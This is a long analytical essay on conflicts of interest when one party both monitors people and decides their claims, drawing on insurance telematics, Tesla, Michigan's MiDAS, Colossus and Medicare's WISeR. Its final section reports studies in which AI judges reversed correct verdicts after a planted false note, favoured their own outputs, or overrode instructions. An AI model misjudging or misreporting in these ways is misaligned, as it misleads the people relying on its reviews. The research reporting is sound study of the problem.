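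The Financial Ombudsman Service describes a customer, Maria, whose insurer gave her seven days' notice of cancellation because its system had recorded her at 125 mph on a motorway. She denied it, and the insurer stood by its decision. Her car was an unmodified small hatchback with a top speed of 112 mph, which the insurer could easily have looked up, and the reading was taken during rush hour. The ombudsman service concluded that the event probably never happened. It told the insurer to delete the cancellation from her record, pay the extra cost of her new policy and give her £200.

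Another insurer accused a student, Cydney Crean, of speeding on three occasions when home CCTV showed her Fiat 500 parked on the drive. Auto Express's *Black box car insurance slammed as malfunctions and complaints rise* reports that the insurer blamed the change to British Summer Time for "data inconsistencies", but only after the magazine intervened.

Accurate readings can also mislead. Mr O, a young driver with a Tesco Bank Box policy, made many short trips to fast food outlets, supermarkets and residential streets, with U-turns and indirect routes. His insurer, Aioi Nissay Dowa, concluded that he was delivering food for money, which his policy excluded, and said it would cancel. He cancelled first so that his record would not show a cancellation by the insurer.

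In *DRN-5566796* (2025), an insurer suspected from trip data that Mr O was making deliveries. He explained that he had stopped at the homes of his girlfriend, mother and boss, at a bus stop where he collected friends, and at a peace garden with a memorial to a friend who had died. The ombudsman went through the trips day by day and pointed out that several of the supposed deliveries ended in car parks, whereas a delivery driver would stop outside people's homes. She thought the insurer had good reason to be suspicious but needed some evidence beyond the trip data before acting. Mr O got £400 and his £80 cancellation fee back, though he still had to pay £1,227.21 for extra miles. The decision does not establish whether software or an employee first spotted the pattern.

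### Software that checks the customer's story

Metromile, an American insurer that charged by the mile, came closest to putting the whole process into one system. Its customers plugged a sensor called Pulse into the car's diagnostic port, mainly to count miles. In 2017 it launched AVA, a claims assistant. According to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Metromile Debuts First-of-its-Kind Automated Claims System* (2017), AVA could use the Pulse data to reconstruct the scene of an accident and "instantly determine if claim details are accurate".

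If the data supported the customer's account, AVA could approve the claim within seconds. If it found a discrepancy, VentureBeat reported, it sent the file to a person on Metromile's own claims team. Only a person could therefore deny a claim, which protected the customer, but how much depended on what the claims team did with flagged files. The handler already knew that the company's reconstruction conflicted with the customer's account, and worked for the company that would have to pay if the customer was right.

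Metromile later sold its tools to other insurers. Claims Journal's *Metromile, an Early Usage-Based Auto Insurer, Offering its Technology* (2020) lists Replay, a "virtual witness" that recreated crashes from Pulse data, and Detect, which alerted claims handlers to suspected fraud. Selling the two separately suggests that they were separate programs, although AVA may have combined them. Another insurer, Lemonade, agreed to buy Metromile in 2021. S&P Global (2021) quoted Lemonade's chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, praising Metromile's models as "informed by real world feedback".

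Specialist suppliers offer insurers a similar combination. Cambridge Mobile Telematics combines data from phones, cars and video in one platform. Madden's *Machine Learning & AI at Cambridge Mobile Telematics* lists both risk scoring and claims automation among the platform's outputs. An insurer could therefore get its price and its account of a crash from the same supplier, though the list doesn't show whether one model produces both.

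Home insurers can use aerial images as evidence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2024 that companies were photographing nearly every building in the United States from planes, drones and balloons, and using computer models to check the pictures for damaged shingles, overhanging branches, debris and undeclared trampolines. The insurer CSAA dropped Cindy Picos, a Californian, and told her that aerial images showed her roof had reached the end of its life. It refused to let her see the images. She paid for an independent inspection, which found that the roof had another ten years left, but CSAA declined to reconsider.

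These pictures mostly show the condition of a house, which is only weak evidence of how anyone behaves, although a trampoline or a pile of debris does show what the owner has been doing. Three different companies can take the pictures, score them and insure the house. That separation would not have helped Picos, because CSAA decided whether to look again, whatever her inspector reported.

### Driving records in court

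Insurers have used black-box data as evidence against claimants in English courts, usually people who were not their own customers. DWF, a law firm, describes a trial in which a mother and son claimed for injuries after a car insured by Admiral hit theirs. The mother said the impact had pushed her car forward four car lengths and that she was still suffering four and a half years later. The black box in the other car recorded a speed of 7 mph at the time of the collision. The court found "fundamental dishonesty", which normally defeats an injury claim in England.

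Insure The Box, another British insurer, used its data on a larger scale. Glennen's *Insure the Box uses telematics to identify £500,000 fraud* reports that the company disproved 31 claims arising from seven accidents in five months. Its records showed the court the real place, time and severity of the collisions. Telematics worked here as its supporters say it can, and honest customers benefit because they pay for fraud through their premiums.

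The data can help a driver too. Insurance Journal (2016) covers a London trial in which another motorist blamed an Insure The Box customer for a crash. The company's data supported the customer's account, and one of its employees explained the data in court. But Insure The Box also needed its customer to win, because otherwise it would have had to pay the other motorist. Ruth, by contrast, is claiming from her own insurer, which saves money if her trip record counts against her. An insurer can choose which trip records to bring to court, and in these trials it chose the ones that reduced what it had to pay.

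In all three trials, however, the insurer had to persuade a judge who gained nothing from the result. Court therefore offers the best protection, but it is also the rarest route, because few people will go to trial over a claim as small as a dented door.

### Tesla

Tesla has more of these roles than any other company discussed here. It builds the car that records the driving, and it also scores the driver and sells the insurance. Customers can buy a policy and submit a claim through the same Tesla app.

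Tesla gives every car a daily Safety Score based on driving behaviour. It averages these scores over up to 30 days, with more weight on days with more miles, and the average helps determine the customer's premium for the next month. The score belongs to the car, so a couple who share a car also share a score. New customers start with an assumed score of 90.

Miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's driver-assistance system, count as 100 whatever happens on them. A driver who scores 80 by herself and uses the system for half her miles therefore gets 90:

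(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 80) = 90

In the states where Tesla applies this formula, customers pay less for insurance if they use another Tesla product more. The discount may be fair if the system crashes less often, but by fixing the score at 100, Tesla assumes this instead of measuring it.

Tesla runs a combined system for premiums, since a bad month of recorded driving can raise a customer's bill. There is much less evidence that it does so for claims. Tesla says on its insurance page that it collects information from the car "to help settle claims". Elon Musk suggested in 2022 that driving data would also make claims "super-fast", because "if there's an accident, there's no argument". He was promising quick repairs, but a customer who thinks the car's record is wrong might want to dispute it.

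On 3 October 2025, California's insurance regulator announced enforcement actions over claims handling against two Tesla companies and State National, an insurer whose policies Tesla sold and serviced. It accuses them of "unreasonable denials and delays in fully paying valid claims", according to Insurance Journal, and of failing to investigate claims fairly. The California Department of Insurance (2025) also alleges that the companies ignored customers' inquiries and did not tell customers that the department could review a denial. The companies could be fined up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and could lose their licences.

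Carrier Management (2025) found that between 60% and 70% of the alleged violations, depending on the company, were failures to answer a claimant within 15 days. Complaints against Tesla's insurance agency rose from 83 in 2022 to 1,481 in the first nine months of 2025, 565 of which the department judged justified. Tesla's agency and State National conceded that they had misjudged staffing and claims volume in late 2022 and early 2023, and for a time the agency had no head of claims. A separate proposed class action also alleges delay and failure to investigate. Its lead plaintiff, Carlos Magana, had his Ram van stolen. The van had no Safety Score, because Tesla computes the score only for its own vehicles.

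The department's *2026 Press Releases*, up to 13 November, include no hearing, settlement or ruling in the Tesla case. This suggests the case is still open, but regulators don't have to publicise every step.

Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026) reports that California is also the only state that does not allow insurers to set car insurance rates from driving data. Tesla's customers there can ask for a Safety Score "for educational purposes only", but it does not determine their premiums. The restriction applies to rates, so it does not by itself keep a car's data out of a claim file. The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* would have let drivers opt in to pricing based on driving data. It would also have barred insurers from using the data to handle claims unless the driver permitted it or supplied the data, which is roughly what Ruth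 might want. A Senate committee shelved the bill in August 2026.

Tesla Property & Casualty agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty in the Texas Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2026), dated 29 July. The department had reviewed 39,481 claims from July 2024 to November 2025 and found that Tesla paid about 10% of them late after accepting liability. Tesla had not paid the interest required by state law on about three-quarters of those late claims. An earlier examination had found unlicensed people handling 5 of 110 sampled claim payments.

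The penalty comes to about $25 for each late claim. Tesla Property & Casualty, which began insuring cars in Texas only in March 2023, told the department that it had since paid $117,384.65 in interest, written new procedures and moved all Texas claims to licensed staff. It also said complaints began to fall in late 2025.

Neither case is evidence that Tesla used driving data to deny claims. California's summary of its charges and the Texas order do not mention driving data. The Texas finding about the 10% concerns claims that Tesla had already agreed to pay. Slow payment and thin staffing can also save an insurer money, but they do not require AI.

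Tesla increasingly pays claims with its own money. It handled claims on State National's policies for that insurer, but it now underwrites more policies itself. S&P Global (2026) attributes part of the growth in Tesla's insurance business, which reached $1.37 billion of premiums in 2025, to this shift. Coverager's *Tesla's licensed carriers report Q2 2026 results* (2026) shows that the carrier in the Texas case spent 30.6% of its premiums on claims and claims handling in the first half of 2026, down from 88.4% a year earlier. Probably more than half of the drop comes from a $37.2 million change in how the carrier estimates future claims. The rest could reflect fewer crashes, higher prices or stricter claims handling, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

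### The cases compared

None of the ten cases in the table shows a single model both interpreting someone's behaviour and judging that person's case. Metromile's AVA comes closest, but it may have been several programs, and people handled refusals. Seven cases (Amazon, Advantage, Ageas, Maria's insurer, Aioi Nissay Dowa, Metromile and Tesla) show only that the same company did both jobs. Most of the insurers among them relied on a device or app that another firm may have made, but according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance*, the insurer is normally responsible for the box and its data. Of the other three cases, the one about breathing machines involved separate companies, a judge decided the court cases, and it is not clear whether CSAA took or scored the aerial pictures itself.

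| Case | Route to the decision | Data passed from monitoring to decision? | One model for both? | One company for both? | Who gains from an adverse decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing machines | Automatic rule on hours of use | Yes, between companies | No | No | Insurer |
| Amazon idle time | Automatic rule, with managers able to excuse gaps | Yes | No, a count of minutes | Yes | Amazon, indirectly |
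| Advantage (Mr L) | Policy term on missing data | Yes, including earlier trips | Not shown | Yes | Insurer |
| Ageas (Mr H) | Policy term on missing data | Yes, the app's log | Not shown | Yes | Insurer |
| Maria's 125 mph | Cancellation after one reading | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Insurer, only if she really was a bad risk |
| Aioi Nissay Dowa (Mr O) | Cancellation notice after a pattern of trips | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Insurer, only if he really was a bad risk |
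| Metromile's AVA | Automatic approval, or referral to staff | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Insurer |
| Aerial images (CSAA) | Images used in the decision to drop a policy | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Insurer, only if the roof really was a bad risk |
| Admiral and Insure The Box trials | Evidence in court | Yes | No | No, a judge decided | Insurer, but not the judge |
| Tesla | Formula for premiums; no documented use to deny a claim | Yes for premiums; Tesla says it also collects data for claims | Not shown | Yes | Tesla, where its own carrier insures the car |

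## Who gains when fault is found

An insurer that refuses a valid claim keeps the money unless someone makes it pay. Whether refusing such claims is profitable on average depends on the size of the claim, the customer's chance of reversing the decision, and what a reversal costs the insurer.

### When a wrongful denial pays

Suppose a valid claim is worth L. An insurer that pays at once spends L. If it refuses, the customer has some chance, q, of overturning the refusal, and the insurer then pays L plus an extra cost, k. Refusing therefore costs q(L + k) on average, which is less than L whenever

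(1 − q)L > qk

The left side is the average saving from customers who never recover their money, and the right side is the average extra cost of losing. They are equal when k = L(1 − q) ÷ q. Unless k is higher than this, refusing valid claims costs no more than paying them. The table gives the break-even cost for a $1,000 claim and for the $10,000 that Ruth's insurer held back.

| Chance of overturning a wrongful denial (q) | Break-even k, $1,000 claim | Break-even k, Ruth's $10,000 |
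|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| 25% | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Even a fair appeal process can leave q very low if few people use it. If one wronged customer in 50 appeals and half of those win, q is 1%. An appeal rate that low is plausible, since patients with HealthCare.gov plans appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims, according to the health research organisation KFF.

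The extra cost k includes interest, legal fees, staff time and any penalty from a regulator. Penalties can be small when spread over many claims. In Texas, for example, Tesla's insurer paid roughly $25 per late claim.

Courts in many US states can also award damages for bad faith, sometimes including punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal crash in Utah, which left him facing a judgment of more than three times his cover. The Utah Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, partly because State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 such cases. In the formula, a q of one in 50,000 likewise requires a k of about 50,000 times L.

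The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award, saying that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If k can't exceed nine times L, it deters wrongful denials only where q is above 10%. Compensation can cover distress as well as the unpaid claim, so k can be somewhat higher than that. For most employer health plans k is much lower, because federal law generally gives a patient who wins only the benefit and perhaps legal fees. *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* does, however, let the judge weigh the insurer's conflict of interest.

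The insurer might also lose Ruth as a customer, whether or not she appeals. If each wrongful denial costs the insurer c in future profit, denial pays only when (1 − q)L > qk + c. With L at $1,000, q at 1% and k at $1,000, denial loses money if c exceeds $980, which is plausible for a customer who would otherwise have stayed for years. A person injured by a customer has no policy with the insurer to cancel, so c is close to zero for that person's claim.

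The formula assumes that the insurer knows which claims are valid, but in practice it has a mix of false and honest claims that have all been flagged. Take the 670 flagged claims from the earlier example, 180 false and 490 honest, and suppose each is worth $1,000. If the insurer refuses them all and one honest claimant in ten gets the refusal overturned, it saves $180,000 on false claims and $441,000 on honest ones. If it could instead sort them perfectly for $100 each, it would spend $67,000 on checking and pay the honest claimants another $441,000. Checking would save money only if each of the 49 reversals cost the insurer more than about $10,400. A manager with no intention of cheating anyone could decide from these figures that checking isn't worth the expense.

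The formula also treats q as fixed, although a company can lower it by writing vague denial letters or making appeals tedious. And it leaves out employees' consciences. Many claims handlers would refuse to deny a claim they knew to be valid.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had reasons to look harder for fraud. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private vendors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013.

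MiDAS compared the earnings people had reported to the agency with the wages their employers reported each quarter. This was a problem because benefits are weekly. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses his job, and honestly claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $6,000. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, that is about $462 a week, so he appears to have hidden wages in every week he claimed.

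According to claimants who later sued, MiDAS then sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a person accused over $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest. The trade magazine Government Technology called this the highest such penalty in the country and reported that the agency garnished wages and seized tax refunds to collect it. Records showed that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings in August 2015.

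MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first re-examined the more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 47.5% of the first 14,454 were reversed. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. The error rate was therefore about half as high where staff were involved, though staff may have had different kinds of cases.

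By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) adds that everyone in this review had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Without the review, the reversed findings would presumably have stood.

The penalties went into a fund that the agency could spend on its own administration. The *Guardian* reported in December 2016 that the fund's balance had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and that lawmakers had just voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. This resembles *Ward v. Monroeville*, in which a village depended on the fines its mayor imposed. Nobody has shown that officials kept MiDAS running for the money, and collecting neglected penalties was a legitimate aim. But the agency's only risk in accusing an honest person was that it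 might later have to return the money.

The litigation eventually cost the state money. In February 2017 the agency settled a federal suit by agreeing to keep people in charge of fraud findings, a change it had already made (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A second case sought damages in the state courts. The agency had taken the tax refunds of its lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, before conceding that he owed nothing. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for money when it violated their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

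The $20.8 million that the agency promised in 2017 to refund was the claimants' own money, so only the settlement counts towards k. The settlement comes to about $455 for each of the 44,000 wrongful findings, and the state agreed to it seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Tuning Colossus

An insurer can also save money by paying each claim slightly too little. Colossus, a program from Computer Sciences Corporation that many large US insurers adopted in the 1990s, estimates what an injury claim is worth. A claims handler enters the injuries, the treatment and any lasting effects. The program scores each one for severity, adds up the scores, and converts the total into a range of dollar amounts for the region.

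The conversion depends on how the insurer "tunes" the program with a sample of benchmark claims. Suppose the sample for a neck injury contains ten settlements, nine of $10,000 and one of $40,000. The average is $13,000. If the largest settlement is left out, the average falls to $10,000, and every later claimant with that injury gets an offer 23% lower. The software has still worked correctly, and the handler who reads out the offer may not know about the omission.

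Critics accused insurers of doing this. In 2012, the Consumer Federation of America published a report by Mark Romano, a former claims manager who had worked with Colossus. He wrote that insurers could lower payouts by leaving large settlements out of the benchmarks or by cutting the resulting values by a percentage.

Insurance regulators from more than 40 states had by then examined how Allstate used Colossus. They found that Allstate had not tuned the program consistently across its regions and that managers had not supervised it properly. In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay the states $10 million. It also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus on their claims, to adopt a consistent method for choosing the benchmark claims, and to audit its handling of injury claims. Allstate said the regulators had found no systematic underpayment. The settlement is therefore good evidence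 that Allstate controlled the tuning poorly, but much weaker evidence that it meant to underpay claimants.

Small underpayments are hard to deter. In the neck injury example, L is only $3,000, less than many lawyers would charge to dispute it, and the claimant can't see the benchmark sample. An insurer that underpaid each claim by $3,000 would recover a $10 million payment after about 3,300 claims.

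### Medicare's technology contractors

Medicare began a programme in January 2026 that pays companies for refusing treatment requests. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers six states and runs until the end of 2031. It applies to services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six technology companies review the requests and claims, with software and clinicians. WISeR is not a combined system, because the companies read medical records and don't monitor patients. However, its payment terms are public, which makes them unusually easy to examine.

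CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets the payment for each refused request:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. The discount removes savings that Medicare was already making through its ordinary reviews, based on the share of claims it refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%. A contractor earns nothing for an approval. If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, it earns $225 for a refusal if it has the best quality score and $202.50 if it has the worst.

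Press reports have given a lower rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* put it at up to 20% of the savings. CMS revised its guide in December 2025 to reflect changes in the payment method, which may explain the difference.

A contractor loses its fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. If CMS has already paid the fee, it takes the money back. But the guide sets no further charge for a reversed refusal, so the contractor ends up roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request, minus the cost of the extra work.

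In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS argues that this extra work is a deterrent. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, the contractor bears the cost of each new review, and it can earn only one fee per patient for a given treatment. This gives the contractor a reason to be right the first time when it expects the doctor to persist. But if the doctor gives up, the contractor keeps the fee and has nothing more to review.

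WISeR has other safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal on medical grounds, and a doctor who resubmits a request can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment from a contractor or remove it from the programme, which could cost it far more than a few lost fees. Doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90% approved can skip the reviews for at least a year. A contractor may set a lower threshold, but it has little financial reason to, since it earns nothing from exempt doctors.

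CMS pays the firms that normally process Medicare claims differently, covering what their reviews cost, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. These firms are closer to the mayor in *Dugan*, who drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted. GAO also concluded that CMS should have submitted the WISeR notice to Congress before it took effect.

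EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the records, reported in September 2026 that two contractors in the programme had refused more than 20,000 requests in its first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, though CMS expects an answer within three. Doctors described patients crying from pain while they waited.

CMS had noticed some of this itself and sent warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March, according to Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. It told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. It took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems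 that it said had not affected clinical reviews.

These records don't establish that the fees caused the refusals. CMS chose services it already suspected of being wasteful, and a contractor can refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete, so a high refusal rate could be partly legitimate. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which would have earned it nothing. The delays also look more like the result of a rushed launch than a scheme, since a contractor gets no fee for a request it hasn't decided.

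The first independent figures came out in November. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports on a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In WISeR's first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services combined. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers don't yet know whether patients needed the care they missed. The contractors' fees don't depend on whether patients needed it unless someone resubmits or appeals.

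WISeR may end before researchers can find out. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Hanson reports that the temporary spending law keeping WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Auditors who keep a share

Medicare has paid private auditors based on results before, and the evidence on how that worked is much better. From 2011, four firms known as recovery audit contractors looked for unnecessary hospital stays that Medicare had already paid for. They kept 9% to 12.5% of the money they reclaimed, after appeals. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and then a nurse or medical coder employed by the firm usually read the patient's record.

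*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) reports that auditors found nothing wrong in 57% of the manual reviews in 2011, overpayment by Medicare in 37%, and underpayment in 6%. So the auditors had a strong financial incentive to find overpayments, but found none in most of their reviews. Evidently the law and the hospitals' right to appeal limited them, or their staff were honest.

To measure the programme's effects, Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of a boundary between two audit firms, one of which audited more aggressively. When a firm audited one more percentage point of a hospital's admissions, the hospital admitted about 2% fewer patients. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the rest came from money the auditors took back.

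These savings could mean that hospitals were turning sick people away. Shi tested this with a 2013 rule that barred these audits for stays spanning two midnights. The count started when a patient reached the emergency department, so patients who arrived just after midnight were less likely to reach the second midnight than those who arrived just before. This made the later arrivals' stays more open to audit, for a reason unrelated to health. Hospitals in Florida became less likely to admit the later arrivals, but these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The data did not include deaths outside hospital or other harms that don't lead to a return visit. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that most of the deterred admissions were unnecessary.

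For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration, mostly at the start, when many bought software to check whether an admission met Medicare's rules. Hospitals and others in the industry complained about the programme, and Medicare had scaled it back sharply by 2015.

Shi measured the programme as a whole, but an auditor can make a programme worthwhile and still be wrong about particular patients. The rules leave room for such errors. RTI International's *Medicare Billing Audits* says they are sometimes vague about what counts as medically necessary, so the contractors' clinicians have to decide case by case.

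Recovery auditors are also an imperfect comparison for WISeR or Ruth's insurer. A recovery auditor took money from a hospital after the patient had received care, and a hospital has a billing department and lawyers to fight back. A patient whose doctor gives up on a WISeR request may go without the treatment, and Ruth has to fight her insurer alone. The same percentage fee is therefore more dangerous when it depends on decisions against individuals, because their q is usually lower.

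### Fraud, competition and human adjusters

Insurers also have a legitimate reason to look for fault, because honest customers pay for false claims through their premiums. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, whose members include insurers, estimated in 2022 that fraud costs Americans $308.6 billion a year across all kinds of insurance, including public programmes. Any such total depends heavily on guesses about undetected fraud.

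The Insurance Research Council, which insurers fund, produced a narrower estimate from closed claim files. It concluded that fraud and exaggeration added between $5.6 billion and $7.7 billion to payments for car injuries in 2012, or 13% to 17% of the total. Its reviewers judged from the files which claims looked exaggerated, and an insurer's software can get the same judgment wrong. But even half the lower figure, $2.8 billion, would be a lot for other drivers to pay.

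The denial formula applies to dishonest claimants too. If the insurer catches a false claim with probability p, cheating pays on average unless the penalty exceeds L(1 − p) ÷ p. On this reasoning, Michigan's quadruple penalty was defensible because it would deter a calculating cheat if the state caught more than one in five, but the state never faced a similar penalty for its own false accusations.

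Too little checking is also expensive. Citing a state audit, Bridge Michigan reported that the same Michigan agency paid an estimated $10.2 billion during the pandemic to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible. Not all of that was fraud, because eligibility rules changed several times and some people may have claimed in good faith. The total was still far more than the $20.8 million refunded after the MiDAS review. But employers and taxpayers share the loss from overpayment, while a false accusation can take one person's tax refund.

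Competition ought to restrain private insurers more than it restrained a state agency. An insurer known for refusing valid claims should lose customers. If it has rivals, some of what it saves will go into lower premiums instead of profit, so a wrong finding against Ruth also benefits the company's other customers, each by a tiny amount. But drivers choose an insurer mostly on price, which they can see, and rarely get to test how it handles claims. By a common industry estimate, the average American driver makes a collision claim about once in 18 years. Published complaint figures help, but customers who never learn that an offer was too low won't complain.

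An insurer keeps the money from every valid claim it refuses, whether people or software make the decision, and this conflict of interest existed before software judged claims. In the early 1980s, people at State Farm refused to settle the claims against Campbell. In 2004 UnumProvident, then the largest disability insurer in the United States, agreed with state regulators to pay a $15 million penalty and to offer new reviews of more than 200,000 claims that it had denied or cut off. Regulators had criticised how its staff treated medical evidence.

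Software changes how errors spread. Human adjusters make different mistakes from one another, and some resist pressure, whereas MiDAS could apply the same faulty averaging to every file it processed. If somebody has a reason to look for such an error, it is also easier to trace, because anyone who finds it can search for all the cases it affected.

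## Separating the gathering of evidence from the judging

Checking for errors helps only if the checker can reach a different answer. Running MiDAS again on the same wage reports would have produced the same faulty averages. The value of a second check therefore depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the first.

The fraud detector from the earlier example flagged 670 of 10,000 claims, of which 180 were false and 490 honest, so 27% of its flags were right. Suppose the insurer sends those 670 claims to a second check that also catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it confirms 162 of the correct flags and about 25 of the wrong ones:

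162 ÷ (162 + 24.5) ≈ 0.87

About 87% of the remaining flags are then right, though the second check clears 18 false claims that the detector had caught. If the second check repeats every mistake the detector made, it confirms all 670 flags and the share that are right stays at 27%. The file would also show that two checks agreed, which could make a wrong flag harder to dispute.

A second program that reads Ruth's trip record would probably repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a passenger or a dashcam could correct it.

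*FinVeriQA* (2026) tested how much independent evidence helps by corrupting figures in the text from which a program drew its answers to financial questions. Checking the answers against the same text caught only 35% of the errors, because the text contained the wrong figures too. Checking them against an independent source caught 77%. With a different language model, the rates were 68% and 90%.

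### Fingerprints and the order of evidence

Forensic scientists have studied this problem longer than computer scientists have. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues and an outside expert appointed by the court confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had reasoned partly backwards, because they began to find features of Mayfield's print in the blurred print from the bag once they had seen his.

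Dror, Charlton and Péron used the case in a 2006 experiment with five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints they had declared a match about five years earlier, but was told it was the mistaken Mayfield pair. Only one still called the prints a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one could not decide.

That study was tiny and its suggestion was unusually strong. In a follow-up, Dror and Charlton tested six examiners with more ordinary suggestions, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 6 of 48 earlier decisions, but two of those changes came in comparisons without any added information, so suggestion doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. A Dutch study of shoe print examiners by Kerstholt, Paashuis and Sjerps (2007) found no effect of expectations. Suggestion probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.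 Dror and Hampikian (2011) showed 17 DNA analysts a mixed sample from a rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to it. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four called the sample inconclusive.

One remedy is *sequential unmasking*, which Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA work in 2008. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst may still revise the result afterwards, but has to record the change so that any influence from the profile can be noticed.

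An insurer could handle Ruth's claim the same way. A reviewer would read the statements, photographs and speed record, write down what seems to have happened, and only then see the label "distracted". This adds little work, since the reviewer looks at the same material in a different order. Far more studies have measured the bias this method is meant to reduce than the number of errors it prevents.

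### When a language model reviews the file

An insurer could also ask a language model to review another program's findings. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how easily an earlier finding sways such a reviewer. They asked AI judges to decide whether another AI program had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database. The judges could run code and inspect the result. The researchers then added a false note saying an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

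Across four models and five sets of tasks, the note led models to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In the database example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and still marked the work as a fail. In most of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude models tested, the model likewise gathered the right evidence, wrote down the right conclusion and then reversed it. On four of the five sets, the note turned correct passes into fails more easily than it turned correct fails into passes.

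A monitoring label such as "distracted" acts much like the false note when it appears in a claim file. In a related test on one model, a note that asserted a fault had a far larger effect than one that asked the model to check for it. An insurer would therefore do better to ask the reviewer whether Ruth was handling her phone than to pass on the finding that she was.

Models can also be lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), they rated their earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs credited to other models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model tested on images and text favoured its own output to some degree. Part of this may come from repeating the same mistake rather than from favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that a model marks a wrong answer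 as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Either way, a model is a poor check on its own findings. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adds that confirmation bias can affect both which evidence a model looks for and how it interprets the evidence it has.

Claim files often contain conflicting evidence, and models frequently pick one side anyway. In Xu's *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four models judged 150 factual claims that a fact-checking dataset classed as having conflicting evidence. Although the instructions urged the models to answer "conflicting" when the evidence was mixed, they declared the claim true or false in 21% to 48% of cases.

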